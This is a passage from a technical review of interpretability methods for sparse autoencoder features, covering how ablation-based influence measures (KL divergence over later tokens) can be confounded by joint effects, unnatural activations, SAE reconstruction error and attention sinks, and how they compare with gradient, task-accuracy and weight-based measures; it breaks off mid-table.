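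The same test is misleading with KL divergence. Suppose two independent features each change the log odds between two tokens by a small amount $\delta$ in the same direction. Removing both changes the log odds by $2\delta$, so the divergence is about four times as large as for removing one feature, and about twice the sum of the two separate divergences. The test would therefore suggest redundancy even though neither feature compensates for the other. It is better to look for interactions in the scores and use KL divergence only to describe the size of the combined effect.

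The main difficulty is the number of combinations. If 100 features are active at a token, there are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and about 10³⁰ possible sets. Mueller considers it infeasible to test them all, even with fast approximations, and suggests a greedy search, which at each step adds the component that most increases the effect. Building a set of five from 100 features takes 490 runs per text. But the search starts with the feature that has the largest individual effect, so it could easily miss two features that have an effect only together.

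The problem is much smaller when the researcher only wants to know whether one particular feature matters. The researcher can ablate that feature, then ablate each of the others alongside it in turn. Gong and colleagues use this idea to find backups. They measure how much a component's effect grows once the main components are ablated, which takes two runs per candidate plus two shared runs. In a well-known GPT-2 circuit, their method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The evidence is weaker outside that circuit. The ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

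This method can still miss a feature with two backups if either backup is enough on its own, because it adds only one ablation at a time and never removes both. Mueller also suggests adding a feature where it is absent and checking whether the expected effect appears, which avoids the search. In "The dog that the woman sees", adding the plural feature at "dog" should make "are" more likely. This takes one run per feature and would identify each of two sufficient causes separately, but the model may respond to an artificially added feature in ways it normally wouldn't.

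A joint ablation should also be compared with others that disturb the model about as much, because removing enough features will damage any prediction. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets that disturbed the model about as much as the three main heads did when removed. When they removed these sets instead, a backup head ranked above another head only about 40% of the time, which is no better than chance. The backups were therefore responding to the loss of the main heads in particular, not just to the amount of damage.

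## When measured influence exaggerates or misdescribes a feature's role

Removing a single feature can damage a prediction in ways that have little to do with what the feature does. Ablation replaces the model's activation vector with one the model didn't compute, and this affects the computation in every later layer. Part of the change in the output reflects the feature's role, but the rest may come from how the researcher removed it, and the KL divergence combines the two in one number.

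### Activations the model never produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, describe a small network in which an intervention has the expected effect for the wrong reason. The network takes four numbers and has three units, each of which outputs zero when its input is negative:

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\
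u_2 &= \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5)\\
u_3 &= \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)
\end{aligned}$$

If the three outputs add up to more than zero, the network assigns the input to class A, and otherwise to class B. Each class has two natural inputs. The table shows one from each class and two altered inputs.

| Input | $(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4)$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
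| Natural B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B plus the average difference between the classes | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A with the third number set to zero | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 |

Adding the average difference between the classes changes the network's answer from B to A, but for this input the whole effect comes from the third unit, which is zero for every natural input. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. When they move the altered vector to the nearest mixture of natural A inputs, the third unit returns to zero and the answer returns to B. The effect is therefore misleading evidence that the network uses the average difference to tell the classes apart, because it depends on a route that the network never uses on its own.

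The last row, which is not in their paper, is a zero ablation. It multiplies the sum by five, again through the third unit. But the third number is 1 for all natural inputs, so it can't help distinguish A from B. It acts as a constant that keeps the third unit off. Its influence is real, because the network needs that constant, but this doesn't show that the number carries information about the class.

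Grant and colleagues also tested three common interventions on real models: adding an average difference, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and swapping part of a vector between two inputs. In all three cases, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural activations are from each other. They stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid, because the unnatural part may not affect later layers. An intervention can also seem harmless in one context but change the output in another. This is a particular problem when measuring later-token influence, because each later position uses the altered vector in a new context. An unnatural vector might barely change the immediate prediction but disrupt several later ones, which would give a high Q to a feature the model doesn't use later.

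### Zero, the mean or a value from another text

Zero is a more natural ablation value for an SAE feature than for most other parts of a model, because most SAE features are zero on most tokens. Suppose a feature is active on 1% of tokens, always with a strength of 10. Its mean is 0.1, and a value taken at random from another text is zero 99% of the time. Setting the feature to zero, its mean or a resampled value is then nearly the same ablation.

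The choice between zeroing a feature and replacing it with its mean matters much more when the feature is active everywhere. If its strength is always between 9 and 11, with a mean of 10, zeroing changes it by at least 9 and mean replacement by at most 1. If KL divergence grows with the square of the change, zeroing has at least 81 times the effect. Zeroing measures how much the predictions depend on the feature being present, while mean replacement measures how much they depend on its strength in this particular text. Only the variation in strength carries information about the text.

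Even if a feature is often zero, that value may be unnatural in combination with the values of the other features. For example, a plural feature is zero on most tokens, but presumably never on "dogs". Ablating it there leaves a vector that still represents "dogs" in other ways but isn't plural.

Resampling doesn't necessarily solve this, because Grant and colleagues prove that combining parts of two natural vectors can produce an unnatural one. If the natural vectors fill a circle of radius 1, taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. A researcher could avoid such combinations by replacing the whole vector at "dogs" with the one from "dog" in a matching sentence, but this also changes everything else that differs between the two words.

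If the result is similar for several replacement values and in several contexts, damage is a less likely explanation for it. A researcher can also look for neurons or features that are inactive on ordinary text in that context but become active after the ablation. If freezing them at their original values removes most of the effect, the ablation probably acted through a hidden pathway. Backup components differ in that they already contribute on ordinary text.

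### The SAE's own error

Let $h$ be the original activation vector and $\epsilon$ the part that the SAE fails to reproduce, so that its reconstruction is $h - \epsilon$. If the feature has strength $z$ and decoder direction $d$, the decoded vector after the ablation is

$$h - \epsilon - z\,d$$

If a researcher compares this run with the untouched model, the measured influence includes the effect of losing $\epsilon$. That effect isn't due to the feature, because $\epsilon$ is the same whichever feature the researcher removes at that token.

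SAE reconstruction error can have a large effect on the model's predictions. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* reports that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changes predictions significantly more than a random change of the same size. The error is also partly predictable, so averaging over many texts won't reliably remove it. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a linear map from the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length.

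Two invented features show what this could do to Q, assuming for simplicity that the divergences add up:

| What the measurement includes | Immediate influence | Later-token influence | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE error only | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Feature M only | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Feature N only | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Feature M and SAE error | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| Feature N and SAE error | 0.11 | 0.15 | 1.4 |

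A tenfold difference between the features shrinks to 2.5-fold, and both values of Q move towards the error's value. Both features also pass the 0.05 filter for Gemma more easily than they should.

Rofin and colleagues describe their ablation in two ways. In the appendix, they replace the original vector with the decoded one and compare predictions "with and without the intervention". Read literally, this makes the untouched model the baseline, so the SAE's error would count as part of each feature's effect. In the main text, they describe the ablation as subtracting everything in the residual stream that points along the feature's direction. This would exclude the SAE's error but could remove too much, because other active features can point partly the same way. If the feature contributes 5 along its direction and the others contribute 3, the subtraction removes 8 instead of 5, which could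 make the divergence about 2.6 times too large.

The published values don't show which baseline the paper used. About 89% of the features passed the filter, which would be unsurprising if the SAE's error added to every measurement. But the highest values of Q require texts in which the next prediction barely changed, and those would be hard to get with the error included unless the next token was almost certain. Anyone who builds on these values should check the baseline in the code released with the paper.

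Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, avoid the problem in two ways on the same model, Gemma 2 2B. In one analysis, they use the SAE's reconstruction in both runs, so that the runs differ only in whether the feature is present. In another, they add the error back after removing the features:

$$(h - \epsilon - z\,d) + \epsilon = h - z\,d$$

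Both methods measure the effect of the same vector, $z\,d$. The first does so in a model that is already running on an imperfect reconstruction, while the second leaves the rest of the original activation unchanged. The second is therefore better for measuring what a feature does in the model's normal operation.

Researchers can check existing results by inserting the SAE's reconstruction without ablating any feature and recording the divergence at each position. If this divergence is close to the influence reported for a feature, most of that influence may come from the SAE's reconstruction error.

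### Positions that hold attention in place

Some activations are so large that removing them disrupts almost everything the model does. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran Llama 2 7B on short sentences and found at most four such values among roughly 40,000. The largest was about 2,000, while the median of all the activations was 0.2. The large values occurred on the first token and on the first period or line break.

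Setting a language model's massive activations to zero in the layer where they first appeared cut its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%, close to guessing on several of them. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. Setting the massive activations to their average over other texts left accuracy at 69%. The model therefore needs these activations, but they carry almost no information about the text it is reading.

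*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on more models, including the one for which Rofin and colleagues computed Q. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower values mean better predictions.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
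| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

The damage from zeroing varies enormously, and Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict it. Replacing values with their mean was harmless in all four models.

The tokens with massive activations are often attention sinks, positions that receive a large share of the attention regardless of their content. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how massive activations lead to attention sinks. One or two early layers add huge values to a few tokens, and these values stay in the residual stream until late layers cancel them. Before each attention step, the model rescales every vector to a standard length. For these few tokens, the rescaling leaves little except the huge values, so their vectors are nearly identical in every text. Attention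 heads can then attend to these tokens by default. The content of the first token hardly matters, since in the seven models they examined, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first in a text.

If an ablation weakens an attention sink, later positions must attend more to other tokens. This could change nearly every later prediction, even if the ablated feature carried no information about the passage.

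Researchers still disagree about what attention sinks do. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks adjust how much each head contributes and make some heads concentrate on nearby words. *Contribution Weights* (2026) attributes a more active role to them. Shrinking the information that later positions receive from the first token steadily raised perplexity in Llama 8B, apparently because that information normally counteracts contributions from other tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two other interpretations, that a sink is an empty position a head uses when no token is worth attending to, or that it is a place where the model stores information to retrieve later. A sink's large influence on later tokens could reflect the content of the text if the sink stores information, but would reflect only the loss of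 the head's default position if the sink is empty.

Where an attention sink forms depends on the kind of token as well as its position. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) tested this by inserting an end-of-text token at different places in otherwise identical passages. In standard models, the token became the strongest sink in 88% to 95% of tests.

A model can do without massive activations if it is trained with a design that makes them unnecessary. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with seven billion parameters from scratch, adding a second rescaling step to each part of a layer in one of them. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, while perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8. Sinks remained about as common as before. Another design, which let the model turn down the output of individual heads, removed the sinks with little effect on perplexity. So zeroing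 a massive activation shows how heavily a trained model relies on it, but not that predicting text requires it.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) ranked attention heads by how much intervening on each one changed the probability of the correct token. Many of the top heads were sinks or were becoming sinks, and the researchers had to filter them out to find the heads they were looking for.

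A ranking of features by later-token influence could have the same problem. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists line breaks, periods, commas and words such as "the" and "of" as common sinks, in addition to the first token. One of Gemma's high-Q features responds to colons and other punctuation. It may track the structure of the text or help to maintain a sink, but Rofin and colleagues did not test these possibilities.

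A researcher can check for a weakened attention sink by looking at which predictions change. Removing the plural feature on "dogs" should mainly affect predictions where a verb is due, whereas weakening a sink should affect most later predictions, including those in unrelated passages. The researcher can also measure the length of the vector at the ablated token and how much attention that token receives. Replacing the feature with its mean over similar tokens, such as other colons, is a more direct test. If later predictions then stay the same, the model depends on the feature being present but not on how it varies among those tokens.

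Removing a sink doesn't always have much effect, so it would be wrong to dismiss every result at one. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that, in models that process both images and text, removing a sink in the image shifted its attention to the sink in the text, and the models' answers stayed nearly the same.

### Changes of wording and changes of meaning

An influence can be real, undamaged and correctly measured, and still be easy to misread, because KL divergence ignores what the tokens mean. Suppose four words could follow "The dogs that the woman sees are", and two ablations change their probabilities like this:

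| Next word | Intact model | Ablation that changes the wording | Ablation that changes the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| big | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| large | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| small | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| little | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The KL divergence is 0.22 in both cases, but the probability that the dogs are big or large, rather than small or little, stays at 50% in the first case and rises from 50% to 80% in the second.

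Grouping the words by meaning separates the two kinds of change. If $P_G$ and $Q_G$ are the total probabilities of the groups before and after the ablation, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_G\,\|\,Q_G) + \sum_g P_G(g)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\,|\,g)\,\|\,Q(\cdot\,|\,g)\big)$$

The first term measures movement between meanings, and the second measures movement between words with the same meaning. The terms are 0 and 0.22 for the change in wording, and 0.22 and 0 for the change in size. The researcher has to decide which words to group together, and that depends on the question. "Big" and "large" are interchangeable in a description of a dog but not in a study of word choice.

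A measure designed for the task can make the same distinction, but a single pair of words isn't always enough. The logit difference between "big" and "small" correctly stays the same after the first ablation and rises by 1.39 after the second. But the first ablation lowers the difference between "large" and "small" by 1.39, as if the model now predicted smaller dogs. It is safer to add up the probabilities in each group or to average over many pairs, as Solinsky and Pakhomov did with verb forms.

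Summing over later tokens can make small changes in style look more important than a change in meaning. A feature for formal language might shift each of the nine later predictions in Rofin and colleagues' window by 0.05, for a total of 0.45, about twice the plural feature's hypothetical influence of 0.23 on the prediction of "are". This feature does have a function, but the total doesn't show that the passage's meaning depends on it.

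A consequential change can also produce a small divergence. If an ablation raises the probability of "not" from 1% to 5% and leaves the relative probabilities of all other words unchanged, the KL divergence is only 0.025. Yet when generating text, the model would reverse the meaning of its sentence about four more times in every hundred.

Task measures miss any effect outside the task. A test of verb agreement wouldn't detect that a feature also affects tone. Checking which tokens gained and lost probability at the positions with the largest divergences can help reveal such effects. Hoang and colleagues use the change in every token's score instead of reducing each ablation to one number, so they can check whether removing the same feature affects the same words in different contexts, which a KL divergence can't show.

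## How later-token influence relates to other measures of causal importance

Summing KL divergences over later tokens is one way to measure what a feature does. Researchers also estimate importance from gradients, task accuracy, the score of a single word, or the model's weights, and some train a second system to learn which parts a model needs. These measures capture different kinds of effect, so a feature can rank high on one and low on another without either result being wrong.

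### Total, direct and indirect effects

The total effect of an ablation on an output is the change in that output when every later part of the model is recomputed. Some of this change may pass through one component, such as the attention head that reads from "dogs" at "sees". The direct effect, relative to this head, is the change that remains when a researcher holds the head's output at its original value. The indirect effect is the change when the researcher runs the model without the ablation and sets only the head's output to the value it would have had after the ablation.

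Let $x$ be 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is ablated, let $M(x)$ be the head's output, and let $Y$ be the score of "are". Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total} &= Y(1, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0))\\
\text{direct} &= Y(1, M(1)) - Y(0, M(1))\\
\text{indirect} &= Y(1, M(1)) - Y(1, M(0))
\end{aligned}$$

The direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total effect. Suppose a feature $x$ has the value 1, a head's output is $M(x) = x$, and $Y = 2x + 3M + xM$. The total effect is 6, the direct effect is 3 and the indirect effect is 4. Setting either $x$ or $M$ to zero removes the $xM$ term, so the direct and indirect effects both include it.

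Yao and colleagues use a test like this to find which attention head a neuron works through. They change the neuron's activation and measure the effect on the verb. Then they repeat the change while holding fixed what one head carries from that position, and attribute the drop in the effect to that head. In the example, this gives 6 − 3 = 3 for the head, while changing only the head's output gives 4. Both figures are valid, but researchers should state which one they report.

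Later-token influence is a feature's total effect on the predictions at later positions in a fixed passage. It combines the effects along all paths through attention to those positions.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A feature is necessary for a behavior if removing it destroys the behavior, and sufficient if putting it in place produces the behavior. In formulas, the two scores that Yao and colleagues use for agreement are

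$$\mathrm{Nec}(C) = \frac{G_b - G_{C\leftarrow \text{avg}}}{G_b}, \qquad \mathrm{Suff}(C) = \frac{G_b - G_{C\leftarrow s}}{G_b - G_s}$$

Here $b$ is the original sentence, $s$ is the same sentence with a subject of the opposite grammatical number, and $G$ is the agreement gap, the model's average preference for the verb form that fits $b$. The arrows mean that we replace component $C$'s activation with its average activation or with its activation from $s$.

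Suppose the gap is 3 for the plural sentence and −3 for the singular one. If a component supplies half of the preference and the model simply adds up contributions, ablating the component leaves a gap of 1.5, and swapping in its value from the singular sentence leaves 0. Necessity and sufficiency are both 50%. Now suppose that two components carry the grammatical number and either is enough by itself. Ablating one might leave a gap of 2.7, a necessity of only 10%. Swapping in its value from the singular sentence makes the two components conflict, which might reduce the gap to 0, a sufficiency of 50%.

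Calling a feature "necessary" or "sufficient" claims more than an experiment can show. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) uses both words for features that improve reasoning in one language when activated and harm it in another when suppressed, but warns that it doesn't mean logical necessity or sufficiency. Another feature might compensate on different texts, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, and adding a feature can bypass the computation that normally produces it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) gives an example, similar to the hidden pathway that Grant and colleagues describe, in which raising a normally inactive number changes the output. Such an intervention would pass a test of sufficiency but give a wrong account of how the model works.

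Evidence that features are important is more convincing when removing them makes the answer less likely and keeping only them preserves its probability. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) tested features that a model's direct answer shares with its written reasoning. Removing these features lowered the probability of the answer, and keeping only these features recovered 1.05 times the original probability on average. The figure exceeds 1 probably because some of the features removed in the second test interfered with the answer.

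Later-token influence tests a feature's necessity in context, meaning how much later predictions in a given passage depend on the feature when everything else is in place. It doesn't test sufficiency, because ablation removes the feature rather than adding it. It also doesn't test whether the feature is necessary for a particular behavior, because the KL divergence measures changes across all possible next tokens.

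### Estimating effects with gradients

Measuring features by ablation takes one run of the model per feature. Gradient attribution instead estimates the effects of all features with one backward pass. In the version that Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, call GradSAE, the input is a prompt together with the model's own answer, and the output is a score for each feature $c$ at each prompt token $n$:

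$$g_{n,c} = z_{n,c}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial z_{n,c}}$$

where $z_{n,c}$ is the feature's strength and $Y$ is the model's score for the answer. The product estimates how far $Y$ would fall if the strength went to zero. They then average the scores over the prompt. Since the answer comes after the whole prompt, most of these scores are estimates of an effect on later tokens. Unlike later-token influence, however, they have a sign and concern only the answer.

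Shu and colleagues tested the scores on questions about short passages, using a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They kept only questions the model answered correctly and set the highest-ranked features to zero at every token. The table shows how often the answer still matched exactly.

| Features set to zero | Ranked by GradSAE | Ranked by average strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5% | 94.8% |
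| 10 | 51.2% | 91.8% |
| 30 | 37.8% | 75.4% |

Removing the ten lowest-ranked features left at least 98% of the answers intact under either ranking. Removing a strongly active feature therefore often has little effect on the answer.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* compared gradient estimates of ablation effects with the measured effects in four combinations of model and SAE. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient estimate had the correct direction in 91% to 97% of cases. A linear probe, which predicts the output from how a feature's activation varies across prompts, had the correct direction in only 17% to 35%. In one example, picked after the main analysis, a Gemma model completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that a statistical method ranked first for the task barely changed this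 probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The gradient estimates were close to the measured changes in both cases.

The same shortcut fails for later-token influence, because KL divergence has zero slope at the unablated model and the estimate would be zero for every feature. A researcher can replace the divergence with a signed quantity, such as the difference between the scores of "are" and "is" after "sees". To keep the divergence, the estimate has to go one order further. For a small ablation,

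$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\!\left[\left(z\,\frac{\partial \ln P(x)}{\partial z}\right)^{2}\right]$$

where $P$ is the intact model's prediction at one position. One can estimate this for all features at once. Draw a random token from the model's prediction at each later position, without changing the text, add up the log-probabilities of the drawn tokens and run one backward pass. Then multiply each feature's gradient by its strength, square the result and halve it. Averaged over many draws, this gives the approximate total for all later positions, because the cross terms between independent draws cancel.

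The approximation is poor for large changes. In the running example, an ablation lowers the probability of "are" from 0.9 to 0.6. Even with the correct change in the scores, the formula gives a divergence of 0.14 instead of 0.23. So gradients are best for choosing which features to ablate, and the final number should come from the ablation.

### Ablation during a task

The obvious way to test whether a model needs certain features for a task is to remove them and measure how well it does. Hoang and colleagues did this with Gemma 2 2B on several tasks where the prompt supplies the rule. In one task, Word Content, the examples link sets of words to labels. If a prompt links "produce" and "smell" to the label "find", for example, the model must answer "find" when a new string contains both words among unrelated ones.

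They first selected features that were active at the end of at least 90% of the prompts, including in most groups of prompts that shared the same examples. Then they set all the selected features to zero at the last token of the prompt and recorded accuracy on questions that the intact model had answered correctly. For comparison, they removed 20 random sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly the features were active. These are the results for Word Content with three kinds of SAE:

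| SAE | Features removed | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy with random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Matryoshka | 14 | 19.9% | 94.7% |
| ReLU | 25 | 76.5% | 93.4% |

Removing nine features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, and the random controls make general damage an unlikely explanation. Removing the ReLU features did less harm, even though there were more of them. Across all four tasks and three SAEs, accuracy fell by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. The experiment shows that the model depended on the nine features as a group, but not that it needed every one of them.

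It also tests only immediate influence. The correct answer is a single token right after the prompt, and the ablation is at the prompt's last token. Later-token influence measured from the same position would start one token too late to include the answer. To use it for this task, a researcher would have to ablate features at earlier tokens, for example where the prompt gives the label "find", and measure the effect on the prediction at the end of the prompt.

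Ablating a feature can clearly change a model's output without making the model fail at the task. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) ablated features for particular names in GPT-2 on a task where the model had to complete sentences with the right name. On prompts where a feature's own name was the answer, the right name's lead over the wrong one fell by an average of 0.67, compared with an average lead of 3.71 before any ablation. The model still got 98% of the prompts right with fifteen such features removed. This may be partly because each feature matters for only one name, so removing fifteen has little effect on any single prompt.

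### Features for single words

It is clearer what to measure for single-token features, which respond to one word and its close variants. Cho and colleagues ablated such features and recorded the change in the word's own score at the positions where the feature was active. Ablating them lowered the score significantly more than ablating other features of similar strength in 178 of the 208 layers they tested, counting each combination of model and SAE separately. The effect varied with the kind of word, averaging 0.52 for numbers and 0.06 for ordinary nouns.

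In Gemma 2 2B, the average drop grew from 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers to 0.26 in the last quarter. Features in early layers may still be as important as those in later layers. An early feature for "dog" is probably active mainly on the word "dog", and "dog" rarely follows "dog", so the score of a second "dog" is a poor guide to what the feature does. Many later predictions may depend on the model having recognized the first "dog", and later-token influence would measure that dependence.

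In this case, Cho and colleagues found that early deletions caused about seven times as much downstream disruption as late ones. "Downstream" refers to higher layers, not later tokens, so this result can't replace a measurement of influence on later tokens.

The effect of an ablation also depends on the choice of SAE. For nearly 98% of the features in Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the feature kept the word's rank among likely tokens within twice its original value. In Gemma 3 1B, the same was true for 91% of features from one SAE family and 68% from another. So a model can depend on one SAE's version of a feature without depending on another's.

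### Reading a feature's role from the weights

The measures so far all need text. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) instead start from the weights of the model and its SAE. For each feature, they calculate which tokens would activate it, which tokens it would promote, and how it would affect the next attention layer.

An attention head compares a query at one position with a key at every position it can read, and gives more weight to the keys that match. If $d_i$ is a feature's direction, the match between feature $i$ as a query and feature $j$ as a key is

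$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad q_i = \mathrm{Norm}(d_i)\,W_Q, \qquad k_j = \mathrm{Norm}(d_j)\,W_K$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's weights, $n$ is the length of its query and key vectors, and Norm is the rescaling the model applies before attention. Liu and Deng turn these scores into simulated attention weights, as if every position contained exactly one feature. A feature counts as a key hub if, for at least one head, the ten features that attend to it most give it more than a quarter of their attention on average.

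Key hubs affect later tokens by changing how strongly later positions attend to the token where the hubs are active. They don't have to correspond to any word. Only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models promoted a coherent group of tokens, and the rest tended to be more involved in attention. Describing features only by the words they promote would miss this role.

Liu and Deng then ablated key hubs on the texts that activated them most. This changed the attention from later positions more than ablating a similar feature at the same token did in 88% to 98% of comparisons, depending on the model and layer. The typical effect was 9 to 37 times as large. The calculation from weights had therefore identified features that do affect attention.

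However, a change in attention doesn't necessarily change any prediction. The head may carry little useful information from the token, or other heads may carry the same information. The method also covers only the next layer and leaves out what the head passes on once it attends. Later-token influence includes all of this but doesn't show how the effect comes about, so the two measures complement each other. For example, a punctuation feature that has high later-token influence and is also a key hub may be helping to maintain an attention sink.

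### Learned importance

Some methods take importance into account during training. An early example for SAEs is the end-to-end SAE, which Dan Braun and colleagues introduced in 2024 to find functionally important features. It learns to keep the model's predictions the same when its reconstruction replaces the activations, rather than to reproduce the activations as closely as possible. This affects which features the SAE learns, but doesn't by itself rank them by importance.

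Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, learn a ranking for a given task. The components can be attention heads, neurons or SAE features, and each starts with a score of zero. At every training step, the method picks a random number $k$ and turns the scores $s_c$ into weights between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha_c = \sigma(s_c + b_k), \qquad \sum_c \alpha_c = k$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function and $b_k$ is chosen so that the weights add up to $k$. Each component's activation is then a mixture of its normal value, with weight $\alpha_c$, and its value from a different prompt. Training adjusts the scores so that the model still gives the original answer. Because $k$ keeps changing, the result is an order in which to restore components, whatever the size of the set.

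The method can evaluate components in combination without testing every possible set. On a public benchmark for finding circuits, it averaged 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next best entry. Scores can exceed 1 because a partial circuit can favor the right answer more strongly than the whole model does. Arora and colleagues consider this a flaw in the benchmark's measure and add a measure that rewards small circuits. An older gradient method sometimes matched or beat the standard version of their method on this added measure.

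Their ranking applies to a whole task. They suggest also learning scores for individual examples, and compare this idea to the causal importance function in stochastic parameter decomposition (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025). That method splits a model's weights into many small parts and trains a function to give each part a value between 0 and 1 on each input. A low value means the model can do without some or all of the part on that input, even if other parts with low values are also missing. A value near 1 means the part is needed.

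Two parts can both have a causal importance value near 1 even though removing one changes the output far more than removing the other, so the term differs from everyday use, where "causally important" suggests a large effect. If either of two parts is enough by itself, ablating one at a time shows no effect, but they can't both have values near 0 because removing both would change the output. These values describe parts of the weights, while later-token influence describes features of the activations, so the two measures can't be compared directly.

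### How far the measures agree

Two methods agree most when they are meant to measure the same effect. Arora and colleagues compared their ranking with those of several other methods on the benchmark tasks. The stronger methods, including direct interventions on one component at a time, produced similar rankings. The weaker gradient methods mostly agreed with the stronger ones about attention heads but not about MLPs. A gradient estimate for an SAE feature in an MLP may therefore need more checking than one for an attention head.

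Measures of different outputs agree less reliably. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) compared a GPT-2 model given ordinary further training with one trained to withstand small changes to its word vectors. On the name-completion task, 343 features accounted for 90% of the gradient attribution in the first model, compared with 276 in the second. The second model had the smaller count for all three random seeds used to train the SAEs. Elimadi also set features to zero and measured the KL divergence in the full next-token prediction. This gave the same order for two of the seeds and the reverse order for the third.

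How easy a feature is to describe is another separate property. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and scored each SAE on interpretability and steering. For interpretability, a language model described features and then predicted which texts would activate them. For steering, the researchers amplified features while the model responded to instructions, and another model judged whether the response included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent.

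The rank correlation between the two scores (Kendall's $\tau$) was about 0.30, so for two of the SAEs picked at random, the more interpretable one is also better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was stronger among the sparsest SAEs ($\tau = 0.54$) and slightly negative among the least sparse, although the negative values could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues suspected that many interpretable features are simply bad for steering, so they selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. They define confidence through the $k$ most likely tokens:

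$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \ln p_j$$

and choose the features that change $C_k$ the most in either direction. This improved steering by an average of 52.5% over the best earlier selection method. Among the selected features, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero. So a feature's measured effect on the next token was a useful guide to steering, and once they had used it, how well a language model could describe the features gave no further help.

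These correlations compare whole SAEs, so they don't show how interpretability and steering are related across individual features. Change in confidence is also a narrower measure than KL divergence. If an ablation changed the probability of "are" from 0.9 to 0.1 and that of "is" from 0.1 to 0.9, the confidence in the top two tokens would stay the same, while the KL divergence would be 1.76. Steering acts on a whole answer, so selecting features by their influence on later tokens might work even better, but Wang and colleagues tested only the next token.

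No published study appears to rank features by later-token influence and compare that ranking with how necessary the features are for a task. Rofin and colleagues compared the Q ratio with feature descriptions, steering and look-ahead, but not with task performance. The other experiments discussed here change the feature, the position or the output, so they can't provide this comparison.

A researcher could run such a study without much difficulty by taking agreement sentences like those Yao and colleagues used, ablating each active feature at the subject, and recording the KL divergence at every later position and the change in the agreement gap at the verb. Because both numbers would come from the same ablation, any mismatch between them would be due to which output was measured.

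Later-token influence and necessity for a task seem certain to disagree in some cases. Suppose that after "The dogs that the woman sees" the model gives probability to many words other than verbs, leaving only 0.018 for "are" and 0.002 for "is". An ablation that swaps these two probabilities changes the agreement gap from 2.2 to −2.2. The feature's necessity is then 200% by the formula of Yao and colleagues, but the KL divergence is just 0.035. Ablating a feature for animals could easily produce a larger divergence by changing the probabilities of other nouns and verbs, with no effect on agreement. It is an open question how often such cases occur, and so how well later-token influence would work as a first search for features that a task needs.

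Until someone measures this, it is safer to choose a measure to fit the question and use later-token influence alongside it:

| Question | Suitable measure | What later-token influence adds |
|---|---|---|
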